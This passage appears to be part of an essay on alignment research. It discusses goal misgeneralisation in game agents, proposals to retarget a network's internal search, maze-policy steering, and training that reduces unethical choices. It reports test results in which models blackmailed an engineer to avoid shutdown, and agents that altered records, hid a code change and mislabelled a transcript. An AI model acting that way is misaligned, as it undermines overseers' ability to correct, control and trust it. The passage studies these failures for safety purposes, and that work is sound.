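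A useless key had more influence. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were steps towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress because its training data included text about games. It may have a stored response to keys, or it may place some value on having one. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers could run a devaluation test, in which they tell the model that it loses points for each key and see whether it still goes out of its way to get one.

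They also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but the predicted positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Many errors may therefore come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal, though some moves would match by chance because there are only four to choose from.

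Tests of goal drift come closer to devaluation, because the instructed goal changes partway through. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), models managed a stock portfolio with a goal such as maximising profits or minimising emissions, and the researchers later asked each model what its goal was. When the switch of goals was the only possible cause of drift, models that had drifted almost always named a mixture of the two goals, such as a balanced portfolio of profitable and low-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini was the only model that ever named just the competing goal. The mixture might be a remnant of the earlier behaviour or a reasonable reading of a conversation that contains both instructions, and we can't tell which from the model's stated goal.

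### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A network can act skilfully in new situations and still pursue the wrong thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else is rewarded. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin.

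The reward was correct throughout, but it never distinguished "get the coin" from "go right", and going right appears to have been easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, to separate it from an ordinary failure in which the agent gets stuck or dies. They consider it potentially more dangerous because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to cause very bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one mainly causes accidents.

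The experiment doesn't show that the agent plans, although it looks like a planner with the wrong goal. The agent was a feedforward network, which carries no memory between moves, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. One of their tests points towards a stored policy. During training, a second output of the network, the critic, had learned to predict reward, and its predictions were highest just in front of the end wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, leaving the place where its critic predicted the most reward.

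Another of their agents kept up a behavior after it stopped being useful. It had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, yet the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This could be described as planning for a goal of owning keys or as repeating what used to earn reward, and we can't tell which just by watching the agent collect keys.

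A new obstacle might distinguish a planner from a stored policy. Suppose a barrier blocks the usual way to the right-hand end of a CoinRun level, and the only detour begins by going left. A planner whose goal is to reach the end should take the detour, while a policy of moving right should fail at the barrier. The planner's error, pursuing the end of the level instead of the coin, is harder to notice because the agent still reaches the end. But its behaviour may have a single cause that a developer could correct in one place. The stored policy's error is easier to expose by changing the level, but correcting it may take new training in many situations.

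Varied training helps whether the agent is planning towards a goal or acting from habit. Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an algorithm whose agent went for the coin after continuing to learn in the changed levels without reward information. The first two remedies require developers to guess beforehand which features of the training levels the agent might confuse with its goal.

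### Retargeting a search

If a network searches for good plans, a developer might be able to keep the search and change what it searches for. John Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Researchers would locate the search process inside a trained AI and the AI's internal concept of something worth pursuing, such as what its user intends, then make that concept the target of the search.

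He argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system pursues an objective other than the one its designers trained it for. Choosing a good objective, the outer alignment problem, would remain. For the proposal to work, five things have to be true:

1. The network contains a search process that can serve different objectives.
2. The network represents the objective separately from the rest of the search.
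3. Researchers can find both.
4. The network's own concepts can express the desired target.
5. The rest of the network acts on what the search returns.

On the first premise, the best evidence of search covers only the routes of single boxes in Sokoban. A critic commenting on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* expects search to play a smaller part in any case. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, and then whatever process proposed those ten does most of the selection. A new objective would choose the best of ten plans that the network had generated for the old one.

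The same problem applies to separating the objective from the search. Another commenter imagines someone wanting Stockfish, the chess program, to hold as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. Its search procedure could serve that aim, but its rules for estimating whether a position is winning and its stored table of endgames would be useless. If a network has only ever had one goal, training is likely to build that goal into shortcuts like these.

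Wentworth replies that many shortcuts, such as using the straight-line distance in a maze, depend on the environment and not on the goal. He also expects the network to reuse one search for many smaller problems. A developer would then change only the outermost target, and the search would still generate its own subproblems. The critic comes to accept this as a plausible design for a trained system, but still expects real systems to be more closely tuned to their training.

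The Sokoban network still tries to bring boxes to targets after its route is edited, so editing a route doesn't test whether the objective is separate. An edit to the goal would have to change the plans in every later level, for example by sending boxes to the corners. If the preference for targets is spread across many weights, there may be no single place to make that change.

### A maze network with a movable target

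Researchers have come closest to finding and moving a trained agent's target in a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right instead.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a layer about halfway through this network. It has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activity that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the activity peaks where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze, then checked the most likely move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. That move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different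 place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

They could also redirect the agent by hand. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, targeted each square of 13-by-13 mazes in turn, and calculated the typical probability of each correct move on the direct route. It was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per move, an agent would complete a ten-move route without a wrong step only about 3% of the time, though it might still arrive by a detour. Placing cheese on the square worked better, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found. Squares far from the path to the top-right corner were the hardest to target.

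This meets part of the third premise, since researchers found activity that represents where the agent should go, and changing it changed where the agent went. But the edit only changes the cheese's apparent location, and the network still responds to cheese in the same way. This is more like moving a target in Sokoban than replacing the goal of filling targets. Mini and colleagues also computed the difference in activity between mazes with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent seek cheese less, often as if no cheese were there. Adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more, although one might expect it to if the difference controlled how much the agent valued cheese.

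There is also no evidence that this network searches. Using three distances in each maze, the researchers predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the outcome even after they controlled for the length of the path. An agent that weighed the walk against the reward should respond to path length. Being drawn to cheese that looks close is more like a response to a cue, although a planner might also use straight-line distance as a rough estimate.

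The maze network results therefore suggest that a developer can redirect an agent without finding a search process inside it, as long as its policy takes a location as input. The new target must be a kind the policy already handles. Nothing tried in these experiments would make the agent avoid cheese-like objects or take the longest route.

A location on a grid is also an easy target to express. Wentworth's case for more abstract targets rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in an AI's concepts than "human values". He doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Even simple targets may be hard to edit. Arghal and colleagues could read the goal's approximate position from a single layer of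 their language model, but replacing activity in single layers at the places they probed did not change the model's moves. They had to replace it in all layers at once.

Finally, the rest of the network has to act on the search. In the chess network, later layers often override a good move that look-ahead supports. Suppose an agent chooses between actions using a weighted average of searched and stored values, as in the two-step task, with weight w on the search. Action A leads to the old goal and action B to the new one. After an edit retargets the search, it gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 1, but the stored values remain 1 for A and 0 for B. A is then worth 1 − w and B is worth w, so the agent switches to B only if w is above one half. If practice has reduced w to 0.3, even a perfect edit to the search does not change the agent's choice.

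Wentworth sees something similar in people. He thinks someone could in principle retarget an adult's search, since people take on new jobs and work out how to do them, but he adds that most people mostly "operate out of cache". A system that worked this way would also need its stored responses retrained.

### Whether to encourage internal search

If retargeting worked, designers would have a reason to prefer networks that search, because one change to the objective would carry over to new situations without anyone having to find and correct each response. A planner could also stop producing something as soon as it learned that nobody wanted it any more. Wentworth adds that the approach is simple enough for people to see most of the ways it could fail.

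The argument against goal-directed search is that a system that searches well for ways to achieve the wrong objective will find some that its designers did not foresee. Everitt and colleagues describe excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for an AI to use unethical or unsafe means to reach a long-term goal. They point out that many ethical principles require an agent to hold back; for example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. They suggest that developers might design systems to be less like agents where the situation allows. Wentworth himself concedes that a system without retargetable search might not be very dangerous in the first place.

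Discouraging search would not remove the danger. The CoinRun agent skillfully pursued the wrong goal, and it may well have done so without search. Developers may also have little choice about whether an agent learns to search, because training on tasks with many new situations favors whatever method handles them best.

The usefulness of retargeting depends largely on how good the tools for looking inside networks become. The critic of retargeting prefers other safety methods partly because they still help when these tools are weak. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one could point out that the other's internal activity concerns dangerous pathogens, even if nobody can locate a search or its objective. Such partial knowledge doesn't help with retargeting. Researchers can currently move a target in a maze but cannot rewrite an objective, so the main benefit of encouraging search is still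 hypothetical, while the flexibility that makes a planner hard to predict would come immediately.

### Training with reasons

Developers of language models mostly change behaviour by further training, and the choice of examples can matter more than their number. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. The problem appears in fictional tests that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases, averaged over three such tests.

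Training the assistant on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar cases reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples in which the assistant also explained its behaviour in terms of its values, and the rate fell to about 3%. Roughly tripling the amount of this data lowered it to about 1%.

A very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did as well with a twenty-eighth of the text. The assistant never has to resist temptation itself in these examples. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written account of how it should behave, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit than models trained on cases that resembled the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which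 Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how often models misbehaved but did not examine how the models chose what to do. One interpretation, which they did not test, is that test-like cases would teach a habit of responding to a recognisable cue, while reasons would teach the model the goal behind the response, so that it could work out what to do elsewhere. Explanations may instead help simply by giving training more varied text, and a model can learn to produce good reasons as fluently as it learns to refuse.

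Researchers could design a better test based on devaluation, using a case that closely resembles the training examples but removes the reason for refusing. For instance, the model might find that the records it would normally leave alone are practice copies it has permission to alter. A model with a stored refusal should still refuse, while one that applies the reason should go ahead. A second set of cases should look harmless but contain the same wrong in an unfamiliar form.

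Unfamiliar forms of misbehaviour remain a problem. In a follow-up to the original tests, Anthropic published cases from simulated workplaces in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.
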